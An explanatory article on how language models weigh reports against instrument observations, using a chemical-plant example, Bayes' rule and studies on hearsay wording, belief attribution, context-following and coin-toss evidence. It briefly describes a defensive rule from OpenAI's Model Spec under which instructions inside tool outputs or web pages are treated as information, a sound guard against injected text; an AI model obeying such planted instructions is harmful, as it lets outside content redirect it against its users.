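# Whether language models can tell reports from observations, and what access to sensors adds

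## Reports, observations and what reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program is good at predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in how to answer people, and companies now connect them to search engines, databases, cameras and industrial instruments. A model connected in this way receives both statements from people and measurements from machines, which can differ greatly as evidence. Most direct tests of whether models treat the two differently date from 2025 or later, though psychologists have long studied how people keep track of where they learned something.

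Suppose a chemical plant uses a model as an assistant for the night shift, and the model receives three lines of text about the same storage tank. An operator writes that tank 4 is overheating. The plant's log has the entry "02:14 tank 4 high temperature". The model also queries the tank's thermometer, which returns 96.4 °C.

The operator's message is a report, a statement that a person, document or system passes on to the model. The 96.4 °C is an observation, a record that the event itself produces through an instrument, a camera, a log or a direct check. The thermometer is a sensor, a device or tool whose output depends on the state of the world and not on what anyone says about it. The log entry could be an observation or a report. If the control system wrote it automatically when the temperature passed 90 °C, it is an observation. If a technician typed it at the end of a round because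 a colleague had mentioned the heat, it is a report, even though the text would be identical. An inference is a conclusion from other information. For example, the model might learn that the cooling pump has stopped and conclude that the tank must be warming up, although nobody has reported the warming and no instrument has measured it.

The two versions of the log entry differ only in their provenance, the path by which a piece of information reached the model.

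### Six ways in, one kind of input

A language model first receives training text, which changes its settings. What it can later state from training alone is its training memory. Facts recalled this way usually carry no record of who wrote them or how the writer knew. Everything else arrives while the model is in use: the user's message, a page that a search system has found and pasted in, the result of a tool (a program that the model can call, such as the thermometer query), an image, or a numerical series such as the last hour of temperatures.

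Inside a language model, reports and observations both become vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector, and computes from the vectors how probable each possible next token is. Vision-language models, which also take images, turn them into vectors in the same numerical space as the words. A series of temperatures usually enters as written digits and is processed like any other text, so "96.4" begins as the same tokens whether the thermometer produced it or the operator typed it. A person who touches the tank and then reads a message about it gets the two through different senses. A model doesn't have that difference to go by, so it has to rely on a label, the format of the line, or habits it picked up in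 training to recognize a line as a measurement.

Labels are the most explicit of these. The 2024 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, describes the input to a chat model as a series of messages. Each message has a content field, which holds text or images, and a role field, which names the sender as platform, developer, user, agent or tool. The roles are ranked. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the chain of command, a framework for deciding which instruction applies when instructions from different sources conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the order in the first version as platform, developer, user, tool. It also quotes a default rule under which the model assumes that tool outputs, attachments, images and quoted text contain untrusted data, and treats any instructions inside them as information only.

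That is a sensible defence against web pages that contain instructions to the model. But the ranking only covers whom the model should obey, not whom it should believe. The February 2025 version from OpenAI (2025) likewise attaches its levels of authority to instructions. The thermometer's output, for example, has the lowest rank of all, even though it is the best evidence anyone has about the tank.

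Role labels are also limited because they record only the last step in the path information takes to the model. The label "tool" covers both a thermometer reading and a forum rumour returned by a search engine. If a user copies a genuine reading into the chat, it is labelled as something the user said. Format helps a little, since a timestamp and a unit suggest a machine, but anyone can type them.

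Learned habits are harder to inspect. People often hint in writing at how they came to know something ("apparently", "I saw", "according to"), and a model that predicts such writing well may have learned what the hints imply. Some languages mark this in their grammar. Turkish has a past-tense ending, *-DI*, that grammars traditionally link to what the speaker witnessed or vouches for, and another, *-mIş*, for what the speaker inferred or heard. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, a preprint by Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), uses this contrast to compare people with models. In the study, 75 native speakers finished sentences that began with either a trustworthy source (a text alert about the water supply from the municipality) or a doubtful one (a neighbor talking about the same subject). Among answers with one of the two endings, *-DI* made up 67.7% after trustworthy sources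 and 51.8% after doubtful ones.

Ten open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, then completed 200 such sentences. Gemma-3-27B-IT shifted in the same direction as people, from 98.5% to 88.9%, while Orbita-v0.1 shifted the other way, from 67.5% to 81.5%. Most of the others showed no reliable shift or gave few usable answers, and one gave none. Every sentence in the test reports what somebody else said, so the experiment measures only whether a doubtful source changes the verb, not whether a model can separate hearsay from witnessing. None of the ten was a leading model of 2026. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that exposure to text teaches a model to mark its sources the way people do.

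### Two meanings of "grounding"

Discussions of what models know about the world often depend on the word "grounding", which has two quite different uses. It can refer to what gives words their meaning or to what gives a claim its evidence.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never reaches anything the symbols stand for. Harnad thought a purely symbolic computer program was in the same position. He proposed tying the elementary symbols to copies of what objects project onto the senses and to learned detectors for the features that distinguish a category, such as horses.

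Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied this worry to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, and argue that a system trained only on expressions lacks the data to learn that relation. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus manages small talk well, and when the other castaway describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with praise it has seen used before. But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with anything in the world.

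Coelho Mollo and Millière's reply distinguishes five notions of grounding and argues that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it represents, is relevant to the problem. The peer-reviewed version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for it. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. On this view, a model can meet the first condition through text, because the people who wrote it live in the world and their writing reflects it. The model can meet the second through further training for accurate answers, which preserves the internal states that help it get facts right. Referential grounding does not require a camera, and a camera is not sufficient for it, because a model that receives pixels may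 still have learned only patterns among them.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to this reply on the grounds that such a model's connection to the world comes from the human raters who judge its answers, whereas the theory behind the two conditions gained its credibility from organisms that succeed or fail at feeding and escaping danger. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments, but they grant that a language model's complete dependence on these intermediaries is a substantial difference.

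Whichever side is right, a model could know exactly what "tank" and "overheating" refer to and still have no idea whether tank 4 is hot tonight. The thermometer provides that information without understanding any words. Everything that follows concerns this second sense, the evidence for a claim. The closest of Coelho Mollo and Millière's five notions is epistemic grounding, which links expressions to information in a knowledge base. That notion is too narrow here because a knowledge base may contain only reports.

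*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023), a peer-reviewed conference paper, states the evidential problem formally. A model picks the output with the highest estimated probability given its training corpus and the prompt. No term in that calculation represents whether a sentence is true. If two worlds contained exactly the same texts, but the tank were hot in one and cool in the other, training would produce the same model in both, and it would give the same answer to the same prompt. Training only on true sentences would not remove the difficulty, because a model composes new sentences, and a new sentence can resemble true ones without meaning the same as any of them.

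This proves that training does not guarantee truth, but it does not show how often models are wrong. For well-documented matters, the two imaginary worlds are far-fetched, since people mostly write about fires because there were fires. For the tank tonight, they are realistic, because no training text mentions it and the prompt is the only term in the calculation that can change when the tank heats up.

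Bouyamourn's remedy is a rule he calls evidential closure, which lets the model assert only what is in its evidence or a paraphrase of it. A model that follows the rule is faithful, and it is also factual if the evidence is correct. The model has to recognise paraphrases when its evidence is documents, and must also learn to put measurements into words when its evidence comes from sensors. An assistant that says "tank 4 is at about 96 degrees" is faithful to its reading but still wrong if the thermometer is ten degrees out.

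### What sets a reading apart

The faulty thermometer shows that a sensor reading is also a kind of report. Somebody chose the instrument, calibrated it, named its output and wrote the software that turns a voltage into "tank 4: 96.4 °C". Any of these steps can go wrong. The calibration may drift, or a wiring mistake may label tank 5's temperature as tank 4's. An intruder or a user in the chat may also type a line that looks like a reading.

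A reading is still distinctive because it varies with the event. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the old example of smoke, which carries information about fire because fire causes it. For the tank, the useful test is whether the record would have been different if the tank had stayed cool. A working thermometer's reading would have been different, and so would the operator's message, provided that the operator looked at the right tank, remembered correctly and wrote what they believed.

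The same test distinguishes between kinds of fault. A thermometer that reads ten degrees high still rises when the tank heats up, so its changes are informative even though its level is wrong. If the wires are crossed, the readings track real events, but in the wrong tank. A sensor stuck at 71 °C carries no information. A forged line depends on the forger's intentions, so it is a report in the format of an observation.

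The difference between reports and observations is partly one of degree, and an attentive operator's report may well be better evidence than a reading from a corroded probe. It also matters whether the model can act. A model that can open a cooling valve and query the thermometer again can check whether the reading changes, while a model given only one line of text has to assume that the line reflects the state of the tank.

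### How far a report should move a belief

Probability theory gives a precise answer to how much a piece of evidence is worth, in the form of Bayes' rule. The version in odds is the easiest to use:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a claim before the new information, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Odds compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. This ratio expresses the test in the last section as a number. A record that would look the same whether or not the tank was hot has a ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

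In an invented example, the tank overheats on 1 night in 100. The operator sends a warning on 90% of the nights when it is overheating and on 10% of the nights when it is not, so they are right 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, so a warning raises the odds of overheating from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. The probability is this low because cool nights are so much more common that most of the warnings come on them. It would be 90%, as many people would expect, only if overheating had been as likely as not before the warning.

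Suppose next that the thermometer shows a high temperature on 99% of hot nights and 0.1% of cool nights. A high reading is then 990 times as likely on a hot night as on a cool one, and one such reading raises the probability that the night is hot from 1% to about 91%.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the tank is hot | Chance of it if the tank is cool | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
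| Operator's warning | 90% | 10% | 9 | 8% |
| High reading from the thermometer | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 91% |
| High reading, with a 5% chance that the line is a forgery | 99.05% | 5.1% | 19 | 16% |

If the model had both the warning and the reading, it could multiply the two ratios and reach about 99%, but only if the two sources do not share a fault. If the operator had just read the thermometer's display, the message would add nothing to the reading.

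The last row of the table adds doubt about provenance. The thermometer is as good as before, but the model assigns a 5% probability to the line not coming from it, and a forger would write a high number whatever the state of the tank. This doubt lowers the probability from 91% to 16%. A perfect thermometer would barely help, because the ratio cannot rise above 20 while the chance of forgery stays at 5%.

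## "Someone said" against "you learned": does the wording change the model's estimate?

The wording of a message can also give a model reason to doubt it. A model should usually change its estimate less when someone has merely said something than when it can take the statement as true. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models do this by giving them the same sentence with two different introductions. The study is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and Jhang found no earlier study that made this comparison.

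### How the experiment works

The experiment uses items from δ-SNLI, a public dataset for studying conclusions that new information can weaken. In Jhang's example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest rain, but less strongly once one hears of a water-splashing festival nearby. Each item has a short image caption as its premise, a hypothesis about the scene, and two sentences written by people. One sentence, the strengthener, makes the hypothesis more likely, and the other, the weakener, makes it less likely.

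The prior is the probability the model gives for the hypothesis when the prompt contains only the premise. The posterior is the probability it gives, in a separate conversation, when the prompt also contains one of the new sentences. The new sentence follows either "Here is something else you learned:" or "Someone said that", and the rest of the prompt stays the same. The prompt never includes the model's earlier answer, so the experiment compares responses to different inputs and does not show the model revising an estimate.

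Jhang scores each new sentence like this:

movement = (posterior − prior) × direction

The direction is +1 for a strengthener and −1 for a weakener, so a positive score means that the estimate moved the way the writers intended. The score for an item is the average over its two sentences. The prior appears once with each sign and cancels:

directional movement = ½ × (probability after the strengthener − probability after the weakener)

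One item is about two college football players in a game, and its weakener is that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model from Google, at first gave the hypothesis a probability of 80%. With the "you learned" wording, its estimate fell to 0%, which counts as a movement of +80 points because a weakener should lower the probability. With the "someone said" wording, its estimate rose to 100%, a movement of −20 points. If the strengthener had raised the probability to 90% under both wordings (an invented figure), the item's directional movement would be ½ × (90 − 0) = 45 points with "you learned" and ½ × (90 − 100) = −5 points with "someone said".

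### What the models did

Jhang tested 15 configurations (models with particular settings), ranging from open models with 4 billion parameters to commercial models from autumn 2026 such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two small models that Jhang ran locally answered 240 items, and the other configurations answered 120.

With the "you learned" wording, estimates moved in the intended direction in all 15 configurations, by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. The "someone said" wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. The differences in the other two could be chance, with estimates moving 0.9 points less for gpt-oss-120b and 0.6 points more for Qwen3.5-4B. For seven configurations, Jhang also reports how often the estimate moved the wrong way after a new sentence.

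| Configuration | Movement after "you learned" (points) | Reduction after "someone said" (points) | Wrong-way moves, "you learned" | Wrong-way moves, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
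| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

Most of the models respond to the word "said", but not by much. In these seven configurations, it reduces the movement in the estimate by roughly 5% to 25%. The largest reduction in points, 8.9 out of 28.9 in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, is about 31%. More reasoning made no difference in the one model where Jhang varied it.

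Wrong-way moves became more common in all seven. Jhang concludes that the reported wording changes the direction of some answers as well as shrinking the movement. This is plausible, but noise could produce part of the increase. If the reported wording only shrank the movements, random variation would still push more of them in the wrong direction. When Jhang put the same question to a model twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Faulty labels are a less likely cause. People who checked the original dataset judged about 8.9% of its weakeners to be strengtheners, but both wordings use the same sentences and so have the same faulty labels.

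But noise doesn't explain the football players well, and other items also have large gaps. One item shows a child with a backpack, and the new sentence is that the child is running away from home. Five models gave the hypothesis 0% to 5% when that sentence was introduced with "you learned" and 60% to 85% when it was introduced with "someone said".

The reduction also affected different sentences in different models. In OLMo-2-7B it affected almost only the strengtheners, which raised the probability by 14.4 points when presented as learned and by 4.7 when presented as reported. The weakeners lowered it by about 26 points either way. In GPT-6.1 Sol the weakeners' effect shrank more than the strengtheners', from 24.7 points to 16.5. A single discount for hearsay would have affected both kinds of sentence. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and did not test it.

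Some evidence suggests that the wording also affects how much uncertainty a model expresses. Jhang also asked for five estimates at once, each with a weight. In GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the five estimates were 6% to 11% further apart when a sentence was presented as a report than when the same sentence was presented as something learned. The two small local models did not show this. This was another after-the-fact analysis, and the differences were under one point.

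### Is the discount the right size?

The experiment can't settle this because the dataset's labels give only the direction in which a sentence should push the estimate, and Jhang has no human probabilities for comparison. "Someone" is also unidentified and has no track record, unlike the named sources in later experiments.

Probability theory shows what is missing. Suppose that a report matters only through the truth of the sentence it contains. Let *u* be the probability of that sentence before anyone said it and *r* its probability afterwards. The report should then produce this share of the movement that the sentence would produce if it were certain:

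(*r* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

The report has its full effect when the speaker is perfectly trustworthy (*r* = 1) and no effect when the speaker's word is worthless (*r* = *u*).

GPT-6.1 Sol kept about 79% of its movement, which corresponds to an *r* of about 81% for a sentence that had a 10% chance of being true beforehand. The plant operator in the previous section was nine times as likely to give a warning on hot nights as on cool ones, so a warning would raise a 10% chance only to 50%. For a report from someone that reliable, the model should keep about 44% of its movement. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore discounts too little if "someone" is like the operator, but may be about right if "someone" is a bystander describing what is in front of them. The 81% is a rough figure because the 79% is an average over many sentences that were not equally plausible to begin with.

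Under the formula, wrong-way moves make sense only if *r* is lower than *u*, meaning that the sentence is less likely to be true if the speaker says it than if the speaker says nothing. Jhang reads the 100% answer about the football players as a dismissal of an implausible rumour, but dismissing a rumour should barely change the estimate. If the model gave the players a 1% chance of being 10 years old beforehand, ruling this out would raise its estimate from 80% to about 81%.

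Jhang suggests that a model may have learned from conversation that people often say "someone said that" to signal doubt. Jhang also suggests that the phrase may lead a model to reason about the act of speaking instead of what was said. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also has no neutral wording. "Here is something else you learned" presents the sentence as true, so the difference between the two versions could come from either phrase.

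### What happens when the user says "I believe"

The statement "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains" is strong evidence of what the writer believes but poor evidence about brains. The KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) benchmark tests whether models distinguish what a person believes from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with results for 15 models. A version with 24 models appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

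KaBLE has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Each task uses true and false statements from ten subject areas. The table shows five of the question forms, where *p* is the statement, and the answers Suzgun and colleagues accept when *p* is false.

| Question | Accepted answer when *p* is false |
|---|---|
| Is it true that *p*? | No, or undeterminable |
| I believe that *p*. Is it true that *p*? | No, or undeterminable |
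| I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*? | Yes |
| James believes that *p*. Does James believe that *p*? | Yes |
| James knows that Mary knows that *p*. Is it true that *p*? | No fixed answer |

The third question can be answered without any knowledge of the world, because the sentence before it contains the answer. Yet in the 2024 results, the models confirmed that the user held the stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true and only 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief belonged to James or Mary, they confirmed it 80.7% of the time.

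Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the 24-model version, which separates models released before GPT-4o in May 2024 from GPT-4o and later models. The newer models were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for the older models. The improvement was much larger for third-person beliefs, where accuracy dropped by 1.6% in the newer models and 15.5% in the older ones. The newer models were about 91% accurate on both true and false factual statements.

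The newest models named in published accounts of the study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, date from early 2025. Nobody appears to have published KaBLE results for the leading commercial models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026), tests 10 open models and varies how the user expresses a belief. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50% higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I seriously doubt", it was 14% lower for true claims than for false ones. We would expect this reversal if the models were checking whether the claim was true instead of reading what the user said about it, because a user who doubts a false claim agrees with the facts.

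### Correcting a user and missing what the user believes

In the KaBLE tests, models that were asked what a user believed corrected the user's false belief, according to Nature Asia. A Scimex news summary, *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, wrongly says that the models failed to correct users' false beliefs.

James Zou, who co-wrote the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks it what fraction the user believes humans use. The model asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou takes such answers as a sign that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to.

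One objection to this reading is that a model evidently has to process the user's claim to explain why the 10% figure is a myth. Its mistake is to answer a different question. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management researcher who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, likewise separates attributing a belief from verifying a fact. He describes the models' error as a premature fact check and wants them to register the belief first and correct it afterwards.

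Two results support the objection. The newer models had little trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so they can represent that a person is wrong. In the August 2026 follow-up, telling the models not to fact-check narrowed the gap between true and false claims and raised overall accuracy, while telling them to fact-check lowered accuracy further. On this evidence, the models can usually tell what the user believes, but their knowledge of the subject interferes with the answer.

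The answer is still wrong, and in some uses that matters. If the plant's assistant has to record what the night operator believed about tank 4, it should write "overheating" even when the thermometer shows otherwise, because an investigator may later need to know what the operator believed.

### Which phrasings displace training memory

In KaBLE, what models remember from training interferes with registering a report. A report can also displace something the model already knew. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with different wordings of the claim.

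They took 3,462 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and replaced each with a falsehood, such as that London is. They then wrote each falsehood in 19 ways, which differ in grammatical form, stated source, certainty or tone. After each version the model answered two yes-or-no questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. It counted as following the text only if it rejected Paris and accepted London, and as following its memory only if it did the reverse. Du and colleagues dropped every fact that a model did not know beforehand. Their measure is:

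context-following rate = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow memory)

They tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and left out two that knew too few of the facts. For each of the remaining 16, they ranked the 19 phrasings by how often the model followed them, then compared the average ranks with those from random orderings.

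Six phrasings ranked reliably higher than chance. The models tended to follow the text when it:

- addressed them like a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London")
- told them to remember the claim
- used formal language
- cited an authority such as the World Factbook
- asked them to suppose that the claim was true
- made an emotional appeal.

Four kinds of wording ranked reliably lower, meaning that the models more often relied on what they had learned in training. These were counterfactuals ("If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France"), reports of somebody's belief ("My brother believes..."), weak claims with words like "might", and questions such as "Isn't London the capital of France?".

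Some of this is what a careful reader would do, since a brother's belief is weaker evidence than a reference work, and "might be" is a weaker claim than "is". Other effects have little to do with evidence. For example, baby talk was among the more persuasive phrasings, though tone carries almost no information about how a speaker came to know something. The result for suppositions is ambiguous, because a model that accepts London after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be following the instruction to suppose it.

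Unattributed hearsay ("I've heard that London is the capital of France") is in neither group. This is consistent with Jhang's result because Du and colleagues compare each phrasing with the average rank of all 19, not with a plain statement. Their models could also use a correct answer from memory, while Jhang's had no memory of the scene in the caption.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false text less often than smaller ones. Instruction tuning also reduced the rate in most cases, although Qwen3-8B followed the text 18.1% more often after it. Du and colleagues suggest that the facts larger models have learned may be harder to override. But every claim in the test was false, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring the user. A lower rate may therefore reflect better judgement about sources or only a greater tendency to ignore new information. Distinguishing the two would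 require testing models on true claims they did not already know.

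## Coin tosses shown, summarised or told

A coin whose tosses appear only in the prompt allows a cleaner test of how models weigh new information, because a model can't remember anything about the coin from training and probability theory gives the exact amount by which each toss should change an estimate. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, preprint, November 2026) uses such a coin to compare tosses shown to a model with summaries and reports. It tests nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters and, in less detail, three commercial ones.

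Each prompt opens with the statement that a coin has an unknown but fixed probability of heads. The next line gives the model a belief about the coin in one of four forms:

- a record that lists up to 64 tosses in order
- a summary that gives only the counts, such as 48 heads and 16 tails in 64 tosses
- a told rate, where an unnamed source reports a probability such as 0.75 and the prompt adds that the source's past reports were accurate 95% or 55% of the time
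- an instruction to assume a probability, which in its strongest version applies "regardless of any observations".

New tosses follow, usually 16, with either 4 or 12 heads. The model then estimates either how many of the next 100 tosses will be heads (the expected-count question) or the probability that the next toss is heads (the next-toss question). An ideal reasoner would give equivalent answers to both.

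### How much evidence a belief is worth

After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the ideal prediction for the next toss is:

probability of heads = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula assumes that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The coin's unknown probability can then be represented by a mark at a random place on a line from 0 to 1. Each toss is another random point on the line, and it counts as heads if it lands to the left of the mark. After *n* tosses the line has *n* + 1 points on it, including the mark, and they divide it into *n* + 2 gaps. Randomly placed points are equally likely to fall in any order, so the next one has the same chance of landing in each gap. If *k* of the tosses were heads, *k* + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the mark, so the probability that the next toss is heads is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

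After 48 heads in 64 tosses, the predicted probability of heads is therefore 49/66, or 0.74. After 6 heads in 8 tosses, it is 7/10, or 0.70. If 16 more tosses give only 4 heads, the first prediction falls to 53/82, or 0.65, and the second to 11/26, or 0.42. The two predictions started close together, but the first fell less because it was based on eight times as many tosses.

Psychologists make the same distinction. Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, call the sample proportion the strength of the evidence and the sample size its weight. Griffin and Tversky (2012), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, first published in 1992, report that people's confidence depends more on strength than on weight.

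To measure the weight of a model's belief, Li and colleagues vary the old and the new evidence and fit this equation to the answers:

final estimate = *c* + *a*·π + *S*·κ

Here π is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and κ the proportion in the new tosses. The number *a* is how strongly the final estimate still depends on the old evidence, *S* is how strongly it depends on the new tosses, and *c* is a constant. If *m* is the number of new tosses, the evidence weight is:

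*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

For an ideal reasoner, this weight equals the number of old tosses. The old evidence contains *n*π heads and the new evidence *m*κ, so the final prediction is (1 + *n*π + *m*κ) / (*n* + *m* + 2). This gives *a* = *n* / (*n* + *m* + 2) and *S* = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 2). Dividing *a* by *S* and multiplying by *m* gives *w* = *n*. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 0.78 and *S* is 0.195, so *w* is 64.

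The division also means that *w* stays the same if a model keeps all its answers too close to 50%, because *a* and *S* shrink by the same factor.

### The same 64 tosses in two forms

A summary with the right counts contains everything in the record that matters for predicting this coin, so the summary and the record should each have a weight of 64. The table gives the weights under the next-toss question. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

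| Model | Weight of a record of 64 tosses | Weight of a summary of 64 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27 | 25 |

Across both questions, the models gave 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when shown a record and 9 to 151 when given a summary. Larger models came no closer to 64. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

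The three largest models gave records and summaries similar weights under the next-toss question, but not under the expected-count question. There, Qwen3-235B gave the record a weight of 34 and the summary 100, while Qwen3.5-397B gave the record 20 and the summary 9. One reason is that the same model answered this question in different ways. After a summary and 16 new tosses, 74% of Qwen3-235B's answers repeated the proportion in the summary without adjusting for the new tosses.

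For a more direct comparison that doesn't need the equation, Li and colleagues picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Qwen3-32B was the only model in which it moved about equally far after both.

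It can be reasonable to trust a summary less than the tosses themselves, since whoever counted them may have made a mistake. That would be a discount for hearsay, like the one Jhang looked for with "someone said". But distrust can't explain why Qwen3.8-27B gave a weight of 107 to a summary that reported only 64 tosses, or why the records had low weights.

The layout of the text also affected how strongly Llama-3.1-8B responded to new tosses. When 16 new tosses were placed on a separate line after a record of 64, its prediction of the next letter (H or T) responded to them with an *S* of 0.36, well above the ideal 0.20. When the same tosses continued the record's line, *S* was zero. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller ones could give visibly different predictions when the tosses arrived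 one message at a time rather than all at once. Their predictions also tended to stay too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

### What a source's word is worth

In the smallest models, the tosses shown and the rate told affected different outputs. Llama-3.1-8B's next-letter prediction followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74 (1 would mean following it fully) but barely changed with the rate it was told (slope 0.01). Its answer to the expected-count question barely changed with the record (slope 0.02) but followed the told rate almost fully (slope 0.99).

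This helps to explain an earlier, peer-reviewed result. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that a list of tosses influenced small open models more than a statement of the coin's bias did. The study measured only next-word probabilities, which a statement barely affects in some of these models. If it had asked the models for an estimate, the statement might have had more influence than the tosses.

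A told rate has no fixed weight, unlike a record, because its usefulness depends on whether the source is right. Li and colleagues compare the models with a reasoner who gives the source a 95% or 55% chance of being right and treats a wrong report as uninformative. If the source reports 0.75, this reasoner first estimates 0.74 for the reliable source and 0.64 for the unreliable one. Suppose 16 tosses then produce only 4 heads. This result is about 1,700 times less likely if the source is right than if the coin could have any bias, so even the reliable source now has only about a 1% chance of being right, and both estimates fall to about 0.28. The reasoner should therefore discount a doubtful source from the start, and drop either source once the tosses clearly contradict it.

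Of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the unreliable source at the start and dropped it as tosses came in, under the expected-count question. Before any tosses, its estimate followed the reliable source with a slope of 0.99 and the unreliable one with a slope of 0.82, a much smaller difference than between the ideal slopes of 0.95 and 0.55. After 16 tosses, it kept 83% of the reliable rate's influence and 45% of the unreliable rate's. Qwen3-8B discounted neither source at first, but then kept 77% and 30%. Gemma-3-12B discounted the unreliable source but did not drop it, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither.

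The choice of question made an even larger difference than the source's reliability. Under the expected-count question, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise a told rate at all, while the other five models gave it weights between 11 and 288. Under the next-toss question, Llama's weight was 54 and the others' were between 4 and 23. An instruction to assume a fixed probability should not be revised. None of the six models revised it under the expected-count question, but four did under the next-toss question.

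### An answer without the evidence behind it

Li and colleagues propose that these models re-estimate from the available text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. The weight given to the evidence then depends on what the model extracts from the text. From a summary, it may extract the proportion but not the number of tosses. In the three smallest models, a summary of 64 tosses had at most 3.5 times the weight of a summary of 8, and sometimes had less weight than the summary of 8. A different question or layout can change what the model extracts, and therefore the weight.

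To test whether Llama-3.1-8B relies on a running count, researchers had it process a record of 64 tosses, then blocked everything later in the prompt from attending to the first 48. The model had processed the last 16 with the earlier ones in view, so it could have stored a count there. Yet the record's weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2 and its influence on the prediction fell by about two-thirds, so the model evidently did not use any count it had stored.

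The researchers also changed the numbers a model computes as it reads. In the two models with 8 billion parameters, this could make the model predict as if it had seen more heads. After 16 new tosses, at most 24% of this change remained, compared with 42% or 43% of the change produced by a real record of tosses. When a passage about a library replaced the new tosses, the change remained intact. These results are what one would expect if no evidence supported the artificial belief.

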